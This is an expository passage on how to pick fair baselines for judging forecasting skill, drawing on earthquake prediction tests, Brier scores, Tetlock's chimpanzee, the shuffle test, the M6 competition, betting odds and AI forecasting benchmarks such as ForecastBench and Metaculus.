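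Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, explain that this holds for every strategy without skill only if $\tau$ weights each area by its rate of earthquakes. Suppose that 90% of earthquakes strike a tenth of a country. A permanent alarm there misses 10% of the earthquakes. Measured by area, the alarm covers only 10% of the country, so it appears highly skillful. Weighted by earthquake rate, it covers 90%, which puts it exactly on the diagonal.

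For very large earthquakes, the weights are uncertain. Molchan and Romashkova studied M8, an algorithm that issues alarms for earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in circles 668 km in radius. Its developers reported that M8, together with a companion algorithm, predicted four of the five such earthquakes around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, with a p-value below 1%. If the alarms covered 20% of the weighted space and time, random alarms with the same coverage would catch at least four of the five 0.7% of the time. At 30% coverage, they would do so 3.1% of the time.

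Few places have had enough earthquakes of this size to estimate a rate. Molchan and Romashkova calculated that with weights based on 238 earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more, an unskilled strategy could appear to predict over 30% of earthquakes through skill. With about 8,500 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more, this error falls to about 5%, but the tester must assume that small earthquakes show where large ones will occur. That assumption is doubtful in three of the 19 regions they examined, where small earthquakes were unusually common compared with large ones.

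A tester can also weight the map by a competing forecast. Then $\tau$ is the share of earthquakes that the competitor expected inside the alarms, and a forecaster's results will fall well below the diagonal only if the forecaster knows more than the competitor. Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, developed a test of this kind for forecasts that rank every location by risk. The tester first declares an alarm only in the highest-ranked places, then adds lower-ranked places step by step and plots the results as a curve. The area above the curve is the area skill score, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and averages one half for a random one.

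Zechar and Jordan applied it to a ten-year forecast of California earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, which uses pattern recognition to find "hot spots". They found no significant improvement over a simple map of where earthquakes had happened before. According to Michael Sachs, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, the forecast's developers had reported that 16 of 18 such earthquakes from 2000 to 2005 fell in hot spots. A forecast can achieve this without being better than the map. If, for example, the map gave each earthquake an 85% chance of falling in a hot spot, 16 or more of 18 would do so by chance 48% of the time.

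The official US hazard map, which adds information about known faults, also failed to beat the simple map. *Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm* shows that, with the same data, both the hot spots and the simple map look significantly better than chance when the hazard map is the baseline. A forecast that passes against a weak baseline may therefore add nothing to a stronger one.

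### Forecasts recorded in advance

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) deals with the disputes over definitions by setting the rules in advance. Researchers submit computer models, and the project runs them automatically and compares their forecasts with later earthquakes. According to *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, 27 models produced over 50,000 next-day forecasts for California between August 2007 and August 2018. There were 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more in that time, or about one a week.

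*A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (Bayona, 2023) compares the daily models with a baseline called HKJ, a map of earthquake rates that never changes and so serves the same purpose as climatology. Bayona chose HKJ because it had proved the most informative of the unchanging models for California in 15 years of testing on new earthquakes. In preliminary results, most of the daily models forecast the locations well but overestimated the number of earthquakes, especially in quiet periods.

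For short-term forecasts, the usual baseline is ETAS, a model in which every earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby, which can trigger more in turn. It is a more sophisticated version of the trivial rule. Luen's thesis found that ETAS, with five adjustable settings, did only slightly better on Southern California earthquakes than an alarm rule with one setting, which bases its alarms on the size of the last earthquake.

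Serafini and Bayona (2026) compared the 27 older models with UCERF3-ETAS, a newer model for California. UCERF3-ETAS gave better forecasts in most periods. During swarms, when many earthquakes strike an area without one clear main shock, it was no better than some of the older models, and sometimes worse. UCERF3-ETAS had an advantage because its designers could learn from earthquakes that the older models had to forecast.

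*EarthquakeNPP* (2024) tests machine-learning models against ETAS with a simulation procedure from CSEP. At the start of each day, a model simulates the next 24 hours of earthquakes 10,000 times. The tester checks whether the number and locations of the real earthquakes are plausible given the simulations. The null hypothesis here is that the forecast is right, so a small p-value counts against the forecaster. Even a perfect model would fail a 5% test on about one day in 20. Passing is weak evidence of skill, because a forecast that allows for almost anything will rarely fail, so the comparison with ETAS is still necessary.

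## Is random guessing a fair bar for forecasts given as probabilities?

Random guessing is an even weaker baseline for probabilities than for weather calls. Someone who knows nothing about a list of questions will do better by answering 50% every time than by naming random percentages. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, a test of AI forecasters, define for a yes-or-no question as

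$$(f-o)^2,$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, so lower is better.

### Three ways to know nothing

| Strategy | Average Brier score | Score if 20% of the events happen |
|---|---|---|
| Name a random percentage, all equally likely | 1/3 | 0.333 |
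| Always say 50% | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| Always give the base rate $b$, the share of events that happen | $b(1-b)$ | 0.16 |

The first result is the average of $f^2$ when $f$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it is the same whether or not the event happens. For the last result, a share $b$ of the questions have a score of $(1-b)^2$ and the rest have a score of $b^2$, so the average is $b(1-b)$.

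More generally, if the forecasts have nothing to do with the outcomes, and have an average of $m$ and a variance of $v$, the expected score is

$$b(1-b) + (m-b)^2 + v.$$

The middle term is the penalty for forecasts that are too high or too low on average, and $v$ is the penalty for varying the forecasts without knowing anything. With a base rate of 20%, a random guesser's expected penalty is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.083. Always saying 50% avoids the last term, and always saying 20% avoids the last two. On a list of 100 questions, always saying 50% beats more than 99% of random guessers, so a tester who used random guessing as the baseline would credit someone with skill for answering 50% every time.

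The base rate is the strictest of the three, but nobody knows it exactly until the questions are settled. A fair test estimates it from earlier questions of the same kind. In a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no", according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the share on the main site is around 70%. Always forecasting a 30% chance of "yes", based on the site's history, would have scored about 0.222, almost as good as the 0.221 from using the tournament's actual base rate.

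### Tetlock's chimpanzee

The best-known random baseline outside finance is a chimpanzee throwing darts. It comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which describes a study of 284 experts who made 82,361 predictions, by Big Think's count. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher.

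The "dart-throwing chimpanzee" was a strategy of giving each of the three outcomes the same probability, one third. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports that the phrase caught on as a flashier way of saying "random". The phrase is misleading, because a chimpanzee that threw a dart and gave 100% probability to the outcome it hit would do far worse. If the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, equal probabilities always score 0.667, while the dart scores 0 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.333.

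Overconfident forecasters find it hard to beat equal probabilities. Suppose an expert always gives 80% to one outcome and 10% to each of the other two, and the favoured outcome happens 45% of the time. The expert is better informed than chance but scores 0.83, which is worse than the chimpanzee. The favoured outcome would have to happen 57% of the time for the expert to match the chimpanzee's score. An expert with the same knowledge who gave 45%, 27.5% and 27.5% would score 0.646 and narrowly beat the chimpanzee.

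On average, Tetlock's experts did slightly better than random guessing. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple algorithms and more complex statistical models outperformed the experts. LeCompte adds in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, that experts with rigid, doctrinaire views did worse than open-minded ones and predicted too much change.

Writers often overstate the study's result by citing it as proof that experts are no better than random guessers. The experts did a little better than a baseline that is much stronger than random guessing, and a small group of them did better still. The claim also suggests that anyone could do as well, but Collins notes that other people did worse than the experts. The experts' failure to beat simple algorithms is more damaging, because a government or company could use those algorithms instead.

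### The shuffle test

A forecaster can beat all three baselines for yes-or-no questions without much insight into particular events, for instance by knowing that one kind of question nearly always ends in "no". The shuffle test checks whether the forecaster attached the right probabilities to the right events. The tester randomly reassigns the forecaster's probabilities among the questions, recalculates the Brier score, and repeats this many times.

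Take a forecaster who answers eight questions.

| Question | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| B | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| C | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| D | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| E | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| F | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| G | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| H | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average Brier score is 0.146, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50% or the 0.234 for always giving the base rate of three in eight. The shuffled versions average 0.312, because forecasts this spread out score badly when they are matched to the wrong questions.

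Shuffling the forecasts changes the score only by changing the total probability assigned to the three events that happened. In the real record, that total is 90 + 70 + 30 = 190 points. Of the 56 ways to choose three of the eight forecasts, four total 190 or more (90 + 70 with 60, 40 or 30, and 90 + 60 + 40), so the p-value is 4/56, or 7.1%. The record looks excellent compared with the fixed baselines, but with eight questions it is only suggestive evidence of skill.

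The test can also show that a good score doesn't reflect skill. Suppose that 20 of 100 events happen, and a forecaster gives 30% to half of the questions and 10% to the other half at random. The expected score is 0.17, much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but the shuffled versions also average 0.17, so the test correctly finds no skill. If 14 of the 20 events fall in the 30% half, the score improves only to 0.154, but only 4% of shuffles do as well. The forecaster seems to know something, although always saying 20% would have scored 0.16.

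Forecasts can pass the shuffle test even if their probabilities shouldn't be taken literally. For example, a forecaster might answer 100 questions, half of which end in "yes", with 50 forecasts of 100% and 50 of 0%, and get 60 right. Only about 4% of shuffles would do as well. But the forecaster's Brier score would be 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question. A tester therefore also needs a simple fixed baseline.

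As with stock picks, the random forecasts should be matched to the real ones. If the list mixes questions about next week with questions about next year, the tester should shuffle forecasts within each group, or the forecaster gets credit for knowing that little happens in a week. ForecastBench asks for up to eight forecasts on the same question with different end dates, and the tester should shuffle these as a block.

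### The M6 competition

The M6 competition tested both probability forecasts and investment decisions (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023, *The M6 forecasting competition*). Teams covered 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like stocks) over twelve four-week periods from March 2022. For each asset, a team gave the probability that its return would rank in each fifth of the 100, from lowest to highest. The team also chose how much of its money to invest in each asset or bet against it.

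The forecasts received a ranked probability score, which is a Brier score for ordered categories. If $F_j$ is the total probability that the team gave to the lowest $j$ fifths, and $Q_j$ is 1 if the asset finished in one of them and 0 if not, the score is

$$\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}(Q_j-F_j)^2 .$$

Giving each fifth a 20% probability earns a penalty of 0.24 for an asset that finishes in the top or bottom fifth and 0.08 for one in the middle. Since 20 assets always finish in each fifth, the average penalty is always 0.16. Picking one fifth at random for each asset and giving it a 100% probability would average 0.32, twice as much.

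Of the 163 teams that entered from the start, 38 made better forecasts than equal probabilities, and 47 beat an equal investment in all 100 assets after adjustment for volatility. Eleven teams beat both benchmarks, about the number expected if success at one task were unrelated to success at the other (38 × 47/163 ≈ 11). Makridakis and colleagues report an R² of 0.099 between the two rankings, so a team's rank in one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. The best forecasters tended to build inefficient portfolios, and the best investors tended to submit less accurate forecasts.

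One possible reason is that the forecasting task rewards knowledge that is useless for choosing what to buy. Suppose a volatile stock has a 35% chance of finishing in the top fifth, a 35% chance of finishing in the bottom fifth, and a 10% chance for each of the others. A team that knows this will average 0.19 on the stock, better than the 0.20 for equal probabilities, but still can't tell whether to buy the stock or bet against it. No team beat the investment benchmark in all twelve periods, but three beat equal probabilities in all of them, perhaps because this kind of knowledge also stays accurate over time.

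Many of the entries were also out of date, because the organisers reused a team's last submission when it didn't send a new one. Thirty-nine teams submitted only once, at the start, and only 26 updated every time.

Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors*, compared the teams' investments with 10,000 random portfolios. Each held equal amounts of ten of the 100 assets, chosen afresh every four weeks. The random portfolios had higher Sharpe ratios than most of the teams, though none matched the winners, whose ratios were above 2. The comparison is imperfect because teams could bet against assets or leave up to three quarters of their money uninvested, while the random portfolios did neither. The results are also puzzling because ten random assets should earn about as much on average as all 100, but Schneider and colleagues report a gain for the random portfolios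 as a group and a loss of 1.1% for the equal-weighted portfolio.

Schneider and colleagues also estimated each team's alpha against seven indexes. Alpha was positive for 58 teams, and the largest was 29.8% a year, but no team's alpha was statistically significant, even before correction for the number of teams. This is unsurprising for a one-year record.

### Bets at published odds

A bookmaker's odds imply a probability for every outcome, so they provide a baseline for testing a list of bets. The tester keeps the bettor's bets and stakes, simulates the outcomes from those probabilities, and pays the winners at the published odds. Randomising events while keeping predictions fixed caused problems in earthquake studies, but it is safer here because the odds on each match already reflect earlier results.

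The odds first need to be corrected for the bookmaker's margin. Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.90 on each player in an evenly matched tennis final, so a winning bet of one unit returns 1.90. The implied probability is 1/1.90, or 52.6%, for each player, and the two add up to 105.3%. The excess over 100% is the margin. Dividing each probability by the total removes it and gives 50% for each player.

A bettor who wins 56 of 100 such bets makes a profit of 6.4 units. Someone picking at random would lose 5 units on average, and would win 56 or more bets 13.6% of the time. If the tester forgot to remove the margin and simulated each bet with a 52.6% chance of winning, that figure would be about 28%, and the bettor would look less skilled than the record suggests. Because of the margin, a bettor can also do better than chance and still lose money. Winning 52 of 100 bets is two more than the random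 average, but it loses 1.2 units.

Dividing by the total is accurate only if the bookmaker adds the same proportion to every outcome. In practice the margin is often larger on outsiders. Suppose a football match has odds of 1.50, 4.33 and 7.00 for a home win, a draw and an away win. Simple division gives the home team a 64.1% chance, but the true figure may be nearer 66%. If someone backs 100 such favourites and 70 win, the p-value is about 13% with the first figure and 23% with the second. A tester can run the simulation with each figure and report both results.

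A simulation needs to use a single result for all bets on the same match, so that a bet on the home team and a bet on its striker to score tend to succeed together.

### What AI forecasters have to beat

ForecastBench regularly asks AI systems and, less often, people about future events. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a computer generates the others from data such as stock prices and conflict statistics. Its main comparison group is superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting competitions. In the first results from 2024, where lower scores are better, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096, a survey of the public 0.121 and the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and all three did so much better that beating this baseline would not have distinguished them.

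The benchmark still uses 50% in two ways. It fills in missing answers on the data questions with 50%, and its current scale is built around it. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index, which is

$$(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})\times 100\% .$$

Perfect forecasts score 100%, and always saying 50% scores 50%. When the formula is applied to raw scores, random percentages score about 42%, and always saying 20% when 20% of the events happen scores 60%. So on a list where few events happen, a system can score well above the "uninformed" mark of 50% without knowing anything about the individual events.

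The market's own price is a much stronger baseline for market questions. ForecastBench includes a recent price with each question, so a system can repeat it. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that doing so would have scored 70.9 on the index in August 2026. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the score from copying the price. Of 527 entries with enough settled market questions, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better after correction for the number of entries.

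The two that came closest were a system from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these p-values need no correction, because other people had singled out both before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which got attention because it ranked first on largely the same questions. If the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market had no advantage over it, at least one would reach p = 0.004 about 30% of the time. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, also found that leading models added little beyond the price over 25 rounds, while superforecasters added much more in the one round that included them.

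The best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on market questions. Its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs (p = 0.41), as was that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that they are equally accurate. The superforecasters' answers also date from a single round in 2024, so the comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of different questions. This is the main objection in *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services. The Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

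Metaculus avoids the problem by comparing AI systems with people instead of using a chance baseline. Both get the same questions at nearly the same time, with the human forecasts hidden. The head-to-head score on a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of one side's probability for the actual outcome divided by the other's, so zero means they did equally well. The team of the ten best AI systems was 20 points a question behind ten professional forecasters in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 behind in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points (p = 0.935), equivalent to one side giving the actual outcome 50% and the other 50.13%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

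Results from mixed contests are broadly similar. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind them.

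Beating a market price on a few questions is weak evidence of skill, for people as well as for AI. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 US Senate races with prices on the prediction market Polymarket the day before the election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), with one race still undecided. But the two favoured different candidates in only one race, and much of the superforecasters' lead came from greater confidence in Democrats who won in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. A national swing toward the Democrats would have helped all of those forecasts, so the 16 races may provide little more evidence of skill than a single correct forecast.
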